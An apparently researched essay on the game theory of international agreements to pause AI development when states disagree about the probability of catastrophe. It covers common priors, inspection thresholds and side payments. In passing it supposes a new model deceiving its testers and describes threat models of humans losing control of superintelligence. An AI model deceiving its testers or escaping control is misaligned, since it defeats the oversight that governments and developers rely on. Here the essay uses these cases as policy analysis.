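# Reaching agreement on AI restraint when parties disagree about catastrophe risk

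## Restraint agreements and persistent disagreement about risk

A restraint agreement is an agreement between states to pause, slow or cap the development of advanced AI. Most people who want one fear that developers will build a system far more capable than any human, lose control of it, and leave humanity extinct or permanently powerless. Some of the people who would have to sign think this is very unlikely. Governments negotiating over AI may therefore not agree that there is a danger to restrain, unlike in nuclear talks, where both sides agree about what a warhead does.

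*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes a coalition led by the United States and China. The coalition would ban training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP (the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model), monitor runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP, track AI chips, and outlaw research that leads towards superintelligence. Member governments would forgo useful future AI, accept losses in industry and financial markets, and risk exposing sensitive information to inspectors. The United States would also give up its technological lead.

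Whether that is a good bargain depends heavily on a government's catastrophe probability, or q, which is the chance it gives that AI development, if it goes ahead, will end in loss of control or extinction. In a negotiation between two states, the worried state is the one with the higher q and the sceptical state is the one with the lower q. These labels do not imply that either state's estimate is correct.

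### What leaders and advisers have said

In 2025, Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, put the chance that things go "really, really badly" at 25%, according to Axios in *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026). In September 2026, Evan Hubinger, who leads the company's research on aligning AI with human intentions, put the chance of human extinction within a decade at more than 10%. When reporters asked President Donald Trump about extinction on 10 September 2026, he said he had no concerns about it. He worried that the United States would be in "a very bad position" if it failed to win, according to Constantin (2026) in *Trump waves off AI extinction fears, EU wants global rules*. Trump's technology adviser David Sacks took a similar view that month, saying "I think this is becoming a panic" in CBS News' *It's up to AI developers to ensure their tech is safe*.

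These people were not all answering the same question. "Really, really badly" covers more than extinction, and Hubinger's figure, unlike Amodei's, covers a limited period. Another difficulty is that the numbers come from people who can't sign a treaty, while the president, who can, gave no number.

Forecasters on expert panels routinely give probabilities of catastrophe, but governments rarely do. Outsiders have to infer a government's estimate, q, from its speeches, budgets and votes, which are weak evidence. A government that spends heavily on AI and very little on safety may think catastrophe is unlikely. It may also think catastrophe is quite likely but expect its rival to race regardless, or want victory badly enough to accept the danger. A president who tells reporters he has no concerns might have a q of zero, or he might have a q of 3% and believe that presidents shouldn't sound frightened.

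### Four reasons to disagree about a treaty

The parties may disagree because one government has seen test results, incident reports or intelligence that the other has not. In principle, this is the easiest kind of disagreement to resolve, because sharing the evidence should narrow it. But sharing the evidence may reveal a company's trade secrets or an intelligence service's sources.

The parties may have different priors, meaning the probabilities they assign before seeing the evidence in question, and can therefore remain far apart after seeing identical evidence. For example, a worried state might start by putting the risk of catastrophe at 30% and a sceptical state at 1%. Both watch a new model deceive its testers, and both agree that such behaviour is three times as likely in a world heading for catastrophe as in a safe one. Under Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising probabilities,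 each state multiplies its odds by three. The worried state goes from 30% to about 56% and the sceptical state from 1% to about 3%. Neither has made a mistake, yet the gap between them has grown from 29 percentage points to 53. Ten independent observations of the same strength would take both above 99%, but nobody can promise ten clear warnings before a catastrophe.

Governments may place different values on winning or surviving. Two governments that both put the risk of catastrophe at 10% can still disagree about a treaty if one values victory more. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens and colleagues, 2025) sorts expert opinion into a dominance doctrine, in which the first state to build superintelligence gains overwhelming power over all others; an extinction doctrine, in which humans lose control of it; and a replacement doctrine, in which AI takes over much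 human work without overturning the economic and geopolitical order. A government that accepts the dominance doctrine has far more to gain from a race, and more to fear from losing one, than a government that expects ordinary economic growth. Part of this difference is a factual disagreement about what victory would bring. The rest depends on what each government cares about, such as how much it values national supremacy relative to a small added risk to everyone's survival.

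Finally, some parties may be misrepresenting how worried they are, and each side accuses the other of this. Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026) reports that Jacob Coxon, a researcher who resigned from Anthropic in September 2026, wrote that executives choose sensible-sounding words for the press and express fear in private. Rozen (2026), in *Trump adviser Sacks says AI fears driven by ‘fear-mongering playbook’*, reported that Sacks attributed public concern about AI to advocacy campaigns and media coverage. Hallas (2026), in *David Sacks paints AI panic as political ploy for major players*, reported that he also suggested somebody had "orchestrated" Coxon's resignation. Governments have their own motives to misrepresent their views. A state that is privately worried may act sceptical to get a side payment, meaning money, technology, market access or some other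 concession in return for joining. It may also exaggerate its fear to hurry the others along.

There is some evidence on which reasons for disagreement matter most, though it concerns experts, not governments. Koçak, Puranam and Truong (2026), in *Why They Disagree*, used a group of language models to extract chains of reasoning from interviews on the Lex Fridman podcast. They collected 209 conclusions about existential risk and paired the optimistic ones with the pessimistic ones. In 82% of the pairs, the two conclusions were incompatible. The conflicts came mainly from differing forecasts and beliefs about cause and effect, and seldom from disagreement about current facts. For example, the AI researcher Yann LeCun, an optimist, and the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy, a pessimist, both treat extinction as unacceptable and agree on what today's systems can do. They disagree about how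 fast new capabilities will arrive and whether people could recover from a failure.

If governments resemble podcast guests, neither more data about current systems nor moral persuasion would resolve most of their disagreement about risk. That is a large assumption, because a guest can call extinction unacceptable without giving anything up, whereas a minister has to weigh a small chance of it against other things. Koçak and colleagues also analysed stated reasoning, which may differ from what a speaker privately thinks, so their method can't detect pretence.

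### The common prior and Aumann's theorem

A famous result in game theory seems to rule out honest, well-informed parties staying this far apart. It assumes that the parties share a common prior, meaning that they would assign the same probabilities before learning anything and differ only because they have seen different information.

Aumann (1976) proved in *Agreeing to Disagree* that if two people have the same prior, and their current probabilities for an event are common knowledge, then those probabilities must be equal. Common knowledge is a demanding condition because both people must know the two numbers, each must know that the other knows them, and so on without end. The economists Tyler Cowen and Robin Hanson, in a passage quoted by Econlib, explain the intuition behind the result. Another person's opinion summarises everything that person knows, so someone who learns the opinion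 can learn from the evidence without seeing it.

Aumann illustrates this with a coin of unknown bias. Two people begin by treating every degree of bias as equally likely, and each tosses the coin once in private. One sees heads and now gives a probability of 2/3 to heads on the next toss. The other sees tails and gives 1/3. Once they tell each other these probabilities, each can work out what the other saw, and both move to 1/2.

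Now suppose that each has tossed several times and neither knows how often the other has. A probability of 2/3 could come from a single toss that landed heads or from three heads in four tosses, so neither person can tell from the other's number how much evidence is behind it. If one person's 2/3 came from a single toss and the other's 1/3 came from one head in four tosses, the pooled answer is 3/7. If both made four tosses, it is 1/2. Aumann's result implies that the two will keep exchanging and revising their numbers until they agree, but this may take more than one exchange. Similarly, when a government announces a q of 10%, its listeners can't tell whether the figure is based on years of classified testing or on one alarming briefing.

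The proof starts with the smallest set of possible situations that the parties commonly know contains the truth. The first party's information divides this set into cells. Because the probability it assigns to the event is common knowledge, that probability must be the same in every cell, and so must equal the average over the whole set. The second party's information divides the same set into different cells, and the same reasoning applies. With a common prior, both averages are the probability of the same event given the same set, so the two parties' probabilities must be equal.

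Two parties can know each other's probabilities and still disagree, as a small example from Aumann shows. In an AI version of it, there are four equally likely situations, A, B, C and D, with catastrophe in A and D. One government can tell only whether the truth is in the pair A and B or the pair C and D. Its rival can tell only whether the truth is D. If the truth is A, the first government says 1/2 and the rival says 1/3, and each can work out the other's number. They still differ because the rival can't exclude C, and in C the first government wouldn't know whether its rival's number was 1/3 or 1. Public announcements would resolve the disagreement. Once the rival announces 1/3, everyone can rule out D. When the first government then repeats 1/2, the rival can rule out C as well and moves to 1/2.

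Real governments are far from meeting these conditions. They seldom announce a q, so there is nothing to become common knowledge. Even if they did, Aumann's route from announcement to common knowledge requires the parties to trust each other's word, and rivals negotiating over a strategic technology have good reason not to. Lederman, in *People with Common Priors Can Agree to Disagree*, finds that the proof also requires common knowledge of which prior the parties share and that each of them revises it by the rules of probability. If either condition is weakened, two people can have a common prior and common knowledge of each other's probabilities and still disagree. Few governments would assume that a rival applies Bayes' rule. The two governments also may not share a prior, which the proof assumes.

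### Whether differing priors can be rational

The game theorist John Harsanyi argued that people who had always received the same information would have no rational basis for holding different probabilities. Economists call this case for common priors the Harsanyi doctrine. Some philosophers defend a similar view, the Uniqueness Thesis, which holds that a given body of evidence permits only one fully rational attitude to any claim. On either view, if the worried state and the sceptical state have seen the same evidence and still disagree, at least one of them is reasoning badly.

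Morris (1995), in *The Common Prior Assumption in Economic Theory*, asked why economists had so readily accepted that people have common priors, when they let utilities (how much people want things) vary from person to person. The standard theory of choice derives both utilities and probabilities separately for each individual. Morris also reported a more direct argument, which Lederman quotes. If people had common priors, they could never publicly disagree, yet apparently rational people do so all the time, so the assumption must miss something important about the world. Hellman (2007), in *Common Knowledge and Disparate Priors*, objects on historical grounds that there was never a moment when everyone had the same information and from which their beliefs could later have diverged.

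Public disagreement doesn't refute common priors, and defenders of the assumption have offered two reasons why. Aumann admitted that his theorem might count as evidence against Harsanyi, since people who respect one another do disagree heartily, but he added that they may suspect each other of systematic bias. Lederman's answer is that scientists who have argued for decades may share a prior and still differ because the theorem's hidden conditions fail.

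Lederman rebuts the argument from public disagreement, but gives no positive reason to think that everyone should have the same prior. That is especially hard to show for AI, because there are no earlier superintelligences from which to calculate a base rate. A defender of the Harsanyi doctrine would also have to say which prior is right. Until someone does, telling a sceptical state that its prior is irrational is unlikely to persuade it.

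Hellman shows that when two parties have common knowledge of each other's expectations, the difference between those expectations exactly equals the distance between their priors, suitably measured. Perfect communication would thus remove the part of a disagreement that comes from information and leave the part that comes from priors. Hellman also describes a result, proved by Morris and others, that two parties lack a common prior exactly when there is some bet that both expect to profit from. Negotiators who can't agree on q may therefore still find terms that each side expects to benefit from by its own estimate.

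### Bargaining terms and two games

A party's race value is what it expects to get if there is no agreement and both sides keep developing AI. It depends on the party's chance of winning, how good winning would be, how bad losing would be, and the chance, q, that everyone loses. Other things equal, a higher q means a lower race value, so the state that is more worried about catastrophe has more to gain from a deal.

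The bargaining range is the set of terms that both parties prefer to having no agreement. Terms that look generous to the worried state can fall outside it, because the sceptical state compares them with its own, more optimistic estimate of the value of racing. The range can be empty, and then even skilled diplomats cannot produce a treaty unless someone changes the terms on offer or a party's expectations.

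After signing an agreement, each side must still want to comply. In a prisoner's dilemma, each side does better by breaking restraint whatever the other does, though both prefer joint restraint to a race. Trust alone doesn't solve this, because a state certain of its rival's compliance would still gain by cheating. The agreement therefore needs inspections, with penalties large enough to outweigh that gain. In a stag hunt, each side wants to restrain itself if it is sure the other will, but will abandon restraint if it has enough doubt. Reassurance may be enough in this case, and inspections serve mainly to provide it.

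Scher and colleagues say that developers who fear catastrophe and race anyway face a "collective action problem", a term that covers both the stag hunt and the prisoner's dilemma. They cite Elon Musk, who has indicated that he takes part because the race would happen without him. His remark is consistent with a stag hunt, in which he would hold back if he expected the others to, and with a prisoner's dilemma, in which he would race whatever they did.

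The two sides may be playing different games. A state with a high enough q may see nothing to gain from racing alone, since a system that escapes control would destroy the winner too, so it needs only assurance that its rival will also hold back. A sceptical state under the same treaty may see its rival's restraint as a chance to win the race.

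## How an estimate of catastrophe changes a state's incentives

Whether a state faces a stag hunt or a prisoner's dilemma depends on whether its q is above or below a threshold, so two states that disagree about catastrophe can face different games. *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, an August 2026 post by a philosophy teacher, provides a simple way to find the threshold. The post uses the same q for both states, but the calculation also works with different values, since each state decides by its own estimate.

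### A two-state model

Two states each choose whether to pause or to build superintelligent AI. If neither builds, both get 0. If only one builds, it wins, and if both build, each has an even chance of winning. If the winner keeps control of the AI, it gains W and the other state loses W. If the winner loses control, both states lose D.

Suppose a state breaks a joint pause and builds alone. By its own estimate, it wins and gains W with probability 1 − q, and causes a catastrophe and loses D with probability q. Its expected payoff is therefore (1 − q)W − qD, which falls to zero when q reaches W/(W + D). Above that threshold, a state that trusts its rival to pause has no reason to cheat.

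If both build, the gains from winning and the losses from losing cancel out on average, so each state expects −qD. A state that pauses while its rival builds expects −(1 − q)W − qD, the worst of the four results.

Let W be 1 and D be 9, so catastrophe is nine times as bad as winning is good. The threshold is then 10%. A worried state with a q of 20% and a sceptical state with a q of 2% would value the four outcomes as follows.

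| Outcome for the state | Formula | Worried state (q = 20%) | Sceptical state (q = 2%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both pause | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| It builds alone | (1 − q)W − qD | −1.0 | +0.80 |
| Both build | −qD | −1.8 | −0.18 |
| Only its rival builds | −(1 − q)W − qD | −2.6 | −1.16 |

Both states prefer a joint pause to a race. The worried state would be worse off by 1.0 if it cheated on a rival that pauses, so it is in a stag hunt. The sceptical state would gain 0.80 by cheating, which puts it in a prisoner's dilemma.

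The sceptical state only weakly prefers a joint pause to a race. The pause is worth 0.18 more than the race to the sceptical state, compared with 1.8 more to the worried state. If inspections, lost business and exposed secrets reduce the pause's value to the sceptical state by more than 0.18, it will choose the race unless somebody offers it a side payment.

### How much detection a sceptical state needs

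Suppose inspectors have a probability d of catching a cheat early enough for the other state to resume building on equal terms. A cheat who escapes detection gets (1 − q)W − qD, and one who is caught gets −qD, the value of a mutual race. Cheating stops paying when

d > 1 − (q/(1 − q)) × (D/W).

At a q of 2%, the sceptical state will comply only if the chance of detection is above about 82%. At 6%, that threshold falls to about 43%, and at 10% the state will comply without inspections. In this range, each percentage point added to the sceptical state's q lowers the required chance of detection by roughly ten points.

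Disagreement about risk therefore creates a need for verification. The two governments don't have to agree on the risk of catastrophe if they can build an inspection system good enough to keep the one with the lower estimate compliant. The more worried state would comply without being inspected, but it needs inspectors in its rival's data centres.

Violations also have to be detected in time. Aarne and Petrie (2025), in *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, study agreements in which tamper-resistant processors on AI chips report or block forbidden uses. They assume that discovering a violation starts an open race, and they ask how likely the first cheater is to win it. If discovery is quick, that chance stays near 50%. They value the joint pause at 1, winning at U, and both losing and catastrophe at 0. If q is the chance of catastrophe, cheating is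 worse than keeping to the pause as long as U × (1 − q) × (the cheater's chance of winning) is below 1. With U at 1.5 and q at 10%, the agreement holds if the cheater's chance of winning is below 74%.

Aarne and Petrie use one q for both sides, but their formula also works for states that disagree. The worried state would comply as long as cheating gave it less than an 83% chance of winning, and the sceptical state as long as its chance was below 68%. Even a state that put the risk of catastrophe at zero would comply if its chance of winning was below 67%. The condition for compliance is much stricter in the two-state model, where a state with a q of zero complies only if detection is certain.

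The difference comes from how the models treat defeat. Aarne and Petrie make losing the race as bad as extinction, so a race is a poor gamble even for a state that sees no danger in the technology. They concede that this is unrealistic, since states would probably rather be conquered by humans than destroyed by AI. But a government that dismisses the risk of extinction may still sign an agreement because it fears a less severe defeat. If losing is worth −2 in the two-state model and winning is still worth only 1, the sceptical state values a mutual race at −0.67 instead of −0.18, and the chance of detection it needs falls from 82% to 54%.

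Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, model the timing more fully. Two firms continuously adjust their speed of development while safety research advances at a fixed rate. Once the leading firm has gone beyond what safety research can handle, both firms face a risk of disaster, which can grow as the gap widens. If this risk is low, racing is an equilibrium (neither firm gains by changing course alone), but lasting restraint is not. In a middle range, both are equilibria. If the risk is high, restraint is an equilibrium and all-out racing no longer is. Fudenberg and Koh think their results might also apply to competition between the United States and China.

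They then let each firm hide its internal progress for a fixed time. In the middle range, restraint survives only if this lag is short enough. With the growth and discount rates from one of their examples and a constant hazard, their formula gives a longest tolerable lag of about 0.2 units of time when the hazard is 0.7 and about 0.6 when it is 0.9. Both firms face the same hazard and know it, so the result doesn't cover a worried firm facing a sceptical one. It does suggest that parties who fear disaster less must detect each other's progress sooner for restraint to last.

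### What each state thinks the other believes

A state whose rival is going to build does better by building too, however high its q is, short of certainty. Its expected payoff from building is −qD, whereas pausing would give it the same −qD and a probable defeat as well. Tan (2025), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, calls this the cancellation effect. Catastrophe would harm the leader and the follower equally, so its size doesn't affect the choice between leading and following. *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) has a similar result for a rival that never stops: racing on is worth more than stopping, because the hazard is the same either way.

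Tan concludes that even the prospect of an enormous catastrophe would not deter racers. That follows if somebody will deploy the system regardless. But Tan's players only compare leading with following, and the comparison leaves out a joint pause.

The worried state's decision therefore depends on what it expects its rival to do. In the numerical example, it should build if it thinks the chance that its rival will build is above 56%. For a state with a q of 12%, just over the threshold, that figure falls to 19%. Now suppose that both governments privately have a q of 20%, but each thinks there is a 60% chance that the other is a sceptic who will build. Both will build and end up in a race that each values at −1.8, even though either would have paused if it had known what the other believed.

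Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum argue in *Against racing to AGI* (2025) that cooperation is far from unrealistic if the leading nations come to understand the risks of a race. In this example, both nations understand the risks and race anyway. To cooperate, each also needs good evidence that the other understands them.

Mistakes about a rival's beliefs can also make a treaty needlessly hard to negotiate. If the rival's q is 6% but the worried state thinks it is 2%, the worried state will insist on inspections that catch 82% of violations, though 43% would be enough. A leader who plays down the danger to reassure voters may therefore face more intrusive inspections.

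Fear of catastrophe can also speed up a race when each side trusts its own engineers more than its rival's. Tan calls this the "Saviour's Trap". If D is the harm from a catastrophe, the value of building the system first rises by D multiplied by how much likelier a state thinks disaster is with its rival's system than with its own. Suppose victory is worth 1 and D is 9. A state that sees a 10% chance of catastrophe from its own system and a 20% chance from its rival's then gains an extra 0.9 from leading, almost as much as the value of victory. Both sides can reason this way at once. A high estimate of catastrophe therefore favours restraint when a joint pause looks achievable, but it favours haste when a state thinks somebody will build the system anyway and would rather do it itself.

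### Models in which a pause means slower development

In the two-state model, a state that pauses gives up all chance of winning. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) instead assumes that a pausing state can still reach superintelligence, more slowly but with no risk of losing control. A racing state moves faster but accepts a 15% risk of catastrophe if it wins. A state that pauses alone therefore reduces the danger, because it may still finish first and do so safely.

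Their model has four variables: the frontrunner's lead in capability, the winner's advantage (from 0, where losing safely is as good as winning, to 1, where the winner takes everything), the cost of uncontrolled superintelligence relative to the benefit of a safe win, and uncertainty about whether and how anyone can build it. Writing A for the winner's advantage, C for the cost, s for the safety level of a race (0.85) and σ for the uncertainty, a state whose rival pauses should pause as well if

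C ≥ (A/(1 − s)) × (1 − e^(−B)) × p − 1.

Here B is (1 − s)/σ, the boost from cutting corners, and p is the rival's chance of winning when both make the same choice. A state should pause even if its rival races when

C ≥ (sA/(1 − s)) × (e^B − 1) × p − 1.

For two evenly matched states with A at 1 and σ at 0.1, both race if catastrophe is less than about 1.6 times as bad as a safe win is good (C below 1.6). Roussel and colleagues call this world Preemption. When C is between about 1.6 and 8.9, the states are in Trust, a stag hunt. Above that, they are in Safe Harmony, where each pauses whatever the other does. A fourth world, Subversion, appears when one state is well ahead. The frontrunner pauses because it would probably win anyway, while the laggard races because cutting corners gives it the best chance of winning. With a lead of 0.2 on their scale, Subversion occurs when C is between about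 1.4 and 3.6.

A smaller prize makes restraint easier. If the winner's advantage falls from 1 to 0.7, evenly matched states enter Trust at a C of 0.8. Doubling σ has about the same effect on that threshold and also lowers the threshold for Safe Harmony from 8.9 to 2.2, because states that aren't sure a sprint would succeed have less reason to sprint.

The 15% figure is a judgement. Roussel and colleagues cite median forecasts of about 5% for extinction, a survey in which between 38% and 51% of more than 2,700 researchers gave at least a 10% chance to outcomes that bad, and an older survey that put the chance of a bad or extremely bad result at 31%. They apply the 15% and a single value of C to both states, and leave differing beliefs to future work. Suppose a sceptical state thinks that the same sprint, with the same gain in speed, carries a 2% risk. By their formula, it would join a pause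 between equals only if it thought catastrophe was about 18 times as bad as winning is good, compared with 1.6 times at a 15% risk.

Roussel and colleagues also argue that governments increasingly perceive the danger, which would bring a moratorium closer. Their evidence includes opinion polls, the founding of national AI safety institutes, the declaration that 28 countries signed at the Bletchley Park summit, and the 2023 open letter calling for a six-month pause, which more than 30,000 people signed. These are signs of concern, but they don't measure how much supremacy a government would give up to avoid a catastrophe. Most also date from 2023 and 2024, well before President Trump's remarks on extinction.

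Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025) give a simpler test in *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, published by the think tank RAND. Two countries each develop AI at a normal or an accelerated pace, and one reaches artificial general intelligence first. The first country receives A, the second receives B, and both bear an expected loss c if either accelerates. Let x be the chance that a country at the normal pace beats an accelerating rival. The game is a prisoner's dilemma when (0.5 − x)(A − B) is greater than c, and a coordination game much like a stag hunt when it is less than c.

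Suppose the prizes are 10 and 2, and x is 30%. Accelerating against a cautious rival is then worth an extra 1.6. If a catastrophe would mean a loss of 20, a country with a q of 20% puts its expected loss at 4 and wants to coordinate, while a country with a q of 2% puts it at 0.4 and accelerates. Abraham and colleagues assume that both countries perceive the risks identically, so they don't analyse such a pair. They list differing perceptions among the limitations of their model.

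Much of this work builds on *Racing to the Precipice*, a 2016 paper by Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman. In its model, each team divides its effort between speed and safety, the fastest team always wins, and the chance of disaster depends on how much safety the winner gave up. Surprisingly, teams can become more reckless after learning one another's capabilities. *Information Hazards in Races for Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (Emery, Park and Trager, 2022) found that this holds only when small leads decide the race. When luck plays a larger part, making capabilities public is often safer, because teams that learn they are far apart compete less. In both models, the teams are uncertain about who is ahead but agree on how dangerous a given amount of corner-cutting is.

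| Model | How it represents the danger | What the two sides may see differently |
|---|---|---|
| *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner’s Dilemma* | One chance of doom | Nothing |
| Aarne and Petrie | One chance of doom | Nothing |
| Abraham and colleagues | One shared cost of accelerating | Nothing |
| Roussel and colleagues | A 15% risk from racing and one cost of catastrophe | Nothing |
| Fudenberg and Koh | One hazard rate | The rival's recent progress, if there is a lag |
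| Emery and colleagues | Risk that depends on each side's safety effort | The rival's capability |
| Tan | A chance of failure that falls with time spent on safety | Whose system would be safer |

Tan comes closest to modelling disagreement about risk, but the parties in that model disagree about whose system is safer, not about how dangerous the technology is. The other models' conditions for a stable agreement apply to parties that share a view of the danger. If the parties disagree about it, the conditions have to hold under each state's own estimate, and they are likely to fail under the sceptical state's.

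### If winning is worth as much as catastrophe costs

The 10% threshold assumes that catastrophe is nine times as bad as winning is good. The post quotes Hunter Ash, a critic of AI safety arguments, who says that deterrence fails unless the chance of doom is "well north of 50%". The threshold is 50% if W equals D. The worried state, with a q of 20%, would then gain 0.6 by cheating and would comply only if the chance of detection were at least 75%. The sceptical state would comply only if it were at least 98%. Cheating never has a positive expected gain if D is at least 4 times W for a state with a q of 20%, or at least 49 times W for a state with a q of 2%.

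A commenter on the post thinks winning might be worth that much, because the winner could direct the universe's resources according to its own values, and a leader might personally escape death from old age. The post's author replied that government decision-makers don't consider life extension. The commenter answered that they will start considering it around the time they take extinction seriously, because both ideas follow from taking superintelligence seriously.

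Aarne and Petrie estimate that winning would be worth between 2 and 10 times as much as a joint pause if states valued territory and resources in proportion to their quantity, but barely more than the pause if states were mostly content with what they have. They settle on a ratio, U, of 1.5. Their inequality then implies that cheating is unattractive, even to a state sure of winning, if q is above 1 − 1/1.5, or 33%. (They print this cut-off as 1/U, which would give 67%, but that doesn't follow from the inequality.) The example with W at 1 and D at 9 corresponds to a U of only 1.11, so it assumes much less ambitious states.

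The objection is therefore serious. With a U of 1.5, a state that puts catastrophe at 20% is still tempted to cheat if it expects to get away with it. Nobody has measured how governments weigh supremacy against survival, so a leader's q alone is not enough to establish that the leader is in a stag hunt. A treaty is still possible if both states are in a prisoner's dilemma, but then both need close inspection, not just the sceptical one.

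Alarm can also raise the value a state places on winning. The AI writer Leopold Aschenbrenner, whom the post quotes, argues that governments convinced enough to fear superintelligence will also see that military and economic predominance is at stake. Suppose new evidence raises the sceptical state's estimate of catastrophe from 2% to 8%, but also raises the value it places on winning (W) from 1 to 3. Its gain from cheating rises from 0.80 to 2.04. The chance of detection needed to deter it falls only from 82% to 74%, whereas it would have fallen to 22% if W had stayed at 1.

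The sceptical state may even prefer a race to a joint pause if losing is less bad than winning is good, perhaps because the rivals share many values. If losing is worth −0.5 and winning is worth 1, a state with a q of 2% expects about +0.07 from a mutual race. Perfect inspections wouldn't help in that case, because the state doesn't want the pause.

### When several states can build

With more than two capable states, the most optimistic one can decide for everybody. Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016) show in *The Unilateralist’s Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* that this is a problem even among people who want only the common good. If each can act alone and relies on personal judgement, somebody will act more often than is best for the group. They call this the unilateralist's curse.

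Suppose there are five public-spirited states, any of which could build superintelligence. Every state would receive a payoff of 1 from success and −9 from catastrophe, so building is worthwhile only if the probability of catastrophe, q, is below 10%. The states estimate q at 4%, 12%, 15%, 18% and 26%. The average is 15%, and if that is correct, building gives each state an expected payoff of −0.5. Four of the states hold back, but the state that estimates 4% expects a payoff of 0.6 for everyone and builds.

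The chance that some state builds grows with the number of states able to. Suppose building would be a mistake, but each state independently has a one-in-three chance of estimating the risk of catastrophe at below 10% and building. The chance that at least one builds is 33% with one capable state, 56% with two, 87% with five, and 98% with ten. Real rivals have a further incentive to build, since the winner keeps much of the prize.

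Bostrom and colleagues propose a principle of conformity, which would discourage anyone from acting alone in such cases. The post *Rational unilateralists aren't so cursed* disputes that the curse affects every kind of agent, and agents who allow for their own fallibility do act more cautiously. The state at 4% could notice that four others had considered the same question and held back. If it gave their estimates the same weight as its own, it would move to 15% and hold back too. But if it thinks they simply started from more pessimistic priors, it won't treat their caution as evidence and will build.

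*The Unilateralist’s “Curse” Is Mostly Good* objects that the historical record doesn't support the principle of conformity, as Bostrom and colleagues concede. That is a good reason not to make conformity a general rule, but the objection is weaker for superintelligence, because no historical record could include a gamble that ended in extinction.

Negotiators could try to persuade the most optimistic state, or they could reduce the number of states able to build. In the example above, going from five capable states to two would lower the chance that at least one builds from 87% to 56%. Tracking AI chips, as Scher and colleagues propose, could help reduce that number without changing any state's estimate of the danger.

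## What a worried state can offer a sceptical one

A sceptical state that expects to win an AI race may refuse a joint pause even if inspections are perfect. The worried state can try to change the sceptic's estimate of the danger, or it can accept the disagreement and offer the sceptic something in return for pausing.

Suppose, as before, that winning is worth 1, losing −1 and catastrophe −9, and that inspectors would catch any violation in time. This time the states are unevenly matched, and both agree that the sceptical state would have a 70% chance of winning. A state that gives itself a chance p of winning has a race value of

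(1 − q)(2p − 1)W − qD.

The sceptical state puts q at 2%, so racing is worth +0.212 to it, because a likely victory outweighs what it sees as a small danger. The worried state puts q at 20%, so racing is worth −2.12 to it. An unpaid pause is worth 0 to both, so the sceptical state turns it down. It would accept a pause for a side payment of more than 0.212, and the worried state would pay up to 2.12. At a price of 1, each state would, by its own estimate, do better than by racing, the sceptical state by 0.788 and the worried state by 1.12.

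A bargaining range exists when the two race values, each calculated from that state's own beliefs, add up to less than the total value of the pause. Here they add up to −1.908, so inspections, lost business and exposed secrets could reduce the two states' combined value by about 1.9 before the range disappeared. The deal would survive even if the payment were so wasteful that the sceptical state got only a ninth of the value that the worried state gave up. If catastrophe is less terrible, with D at 1 instead of 9, the range is much narrower, from 0.372 to 0.52.

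Disagreement about catastrophe mostly changes which state has to compensate the other. If both states had a q of 11%, halfway between their actual estimates, the stronger state's race value would be −0.634 and the weaker state's −1.346, so both would accept a pause without compensation. The range of deals both would accept would be 1.98 wide, only slightly wider than the 1.908 when they disagree. As long as catastrophe is at least as bad as winning is good, and the states agree about who would win, no difference in their estimates of q can eliminate that range.

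### If both sides expect to win

This reasoning comes from the study of war. In *Rationalist Explanations for War*, Fearon (1995) asks why states fight when a settlement would spare both of them the losses. He imagines two people dividing $100. Either can start a fight, which costs each of them $20 and gives each an even chance of taking everything. Fighting is worth $30 to each, so both prefer any split that gives each more than $30. But if each is certain of winning, fighting is worth $80 to each, and no division of $100 can give both that much.

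In an AI race, the danger of catastrophe plays the same role as the $20. When two states agree on q and on who would win, their race values add up to −2qD, so a bargaining range exists whenever q is above zero.

Mutual optimism, in which both sides think they are likely to win, can rule out a deal. Suppose both states put the chance of catastrophe (q) at 2%, but one gives itself a 60% chance of winning and the other gives itself 70%. Racing is then worth +0.016 to the first state and +0.212 to the second. Each would demand a payment before agreeing to pause, and neither would make one.

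A higher q in either state would help. The range would return if the first state's q rose to about 4.5%, and at 20% that state's race value would fall to −1.64. If both states had a q above 10%, there would be a range even if each were certain it would win. Fear of catastrophe makes a state easier to satisfy, while overconfidence about winning makes it demand more or offer less.

It is hard to tell whether the United States and China are mutually optimistic about AI. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, note that AI is harder to count than planes or missiles and that assessments of its capabilities are imprecise. Rivals are therefore likely to reach different conclusions about the balance of power. They quote President Trump's claim that the United States is leading China "and all others". But they don't think China is obviously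 trying, at least in public, to reach superintelligence first, so their evidence of optimism comes only from the United States.

Fearon's example is the war of 1904 between Russia and Japan. Russian leaders thought they would almost certainly win. The Japanese chief of staff put his country's chances at fifty-fifty if it attacked immediately. Japan had better intelligence about Russian forces and knew how much its own army had improved, but it couldn't use this knowledge in negotiations. Russia had no reason to believe Japanese claims about the quality of Japanese troops, and explaining the war plan would have made it less likely to work. An AI developer with a secret breakthrough has a similar problem, since demonstrating the breakthrough convincingly may help rivals copy it.

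### Whether rational states can stay optimistic

Fearon accepts the Harsanyi doctrine, so he traces mutual optimism to private information and asks what stops states from sharing it.

Smith and Stam (2004), in *Bargaining and the Nature of War*, instead assume that two nations start with different beliefs about who would win. They model war as a random walk, in which the advantage shifts back and forth until one side wins or the two settle. They find that later disputes are less likely to lead to fighting after a long war than after a short one, presumably because a long war gives both sides more evidence about their relative strength. Each new model in an AI race would provide similar evidence about who is ahead, but much less evidence about whether the final step would be fatal.

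Fey and Ramsay (2005), in *The Common Priors Assumption*, object that differing priors explain very little. They ask what the difference represents if it doesn't come from education, culture or experience. They think saying that nations fight because their priors differ is close to saying that they fight because they like to. They also show that two countries with a common prior can learn the same fact and end up further apart in their beliefs, because each combines it with different private information. Smith and Stam (2006), in *Divergent Beliefs in “Bargaining and the Nature of War”*, reply that their own approach is useful for studying how rational opponents settle such disagreements during a war.

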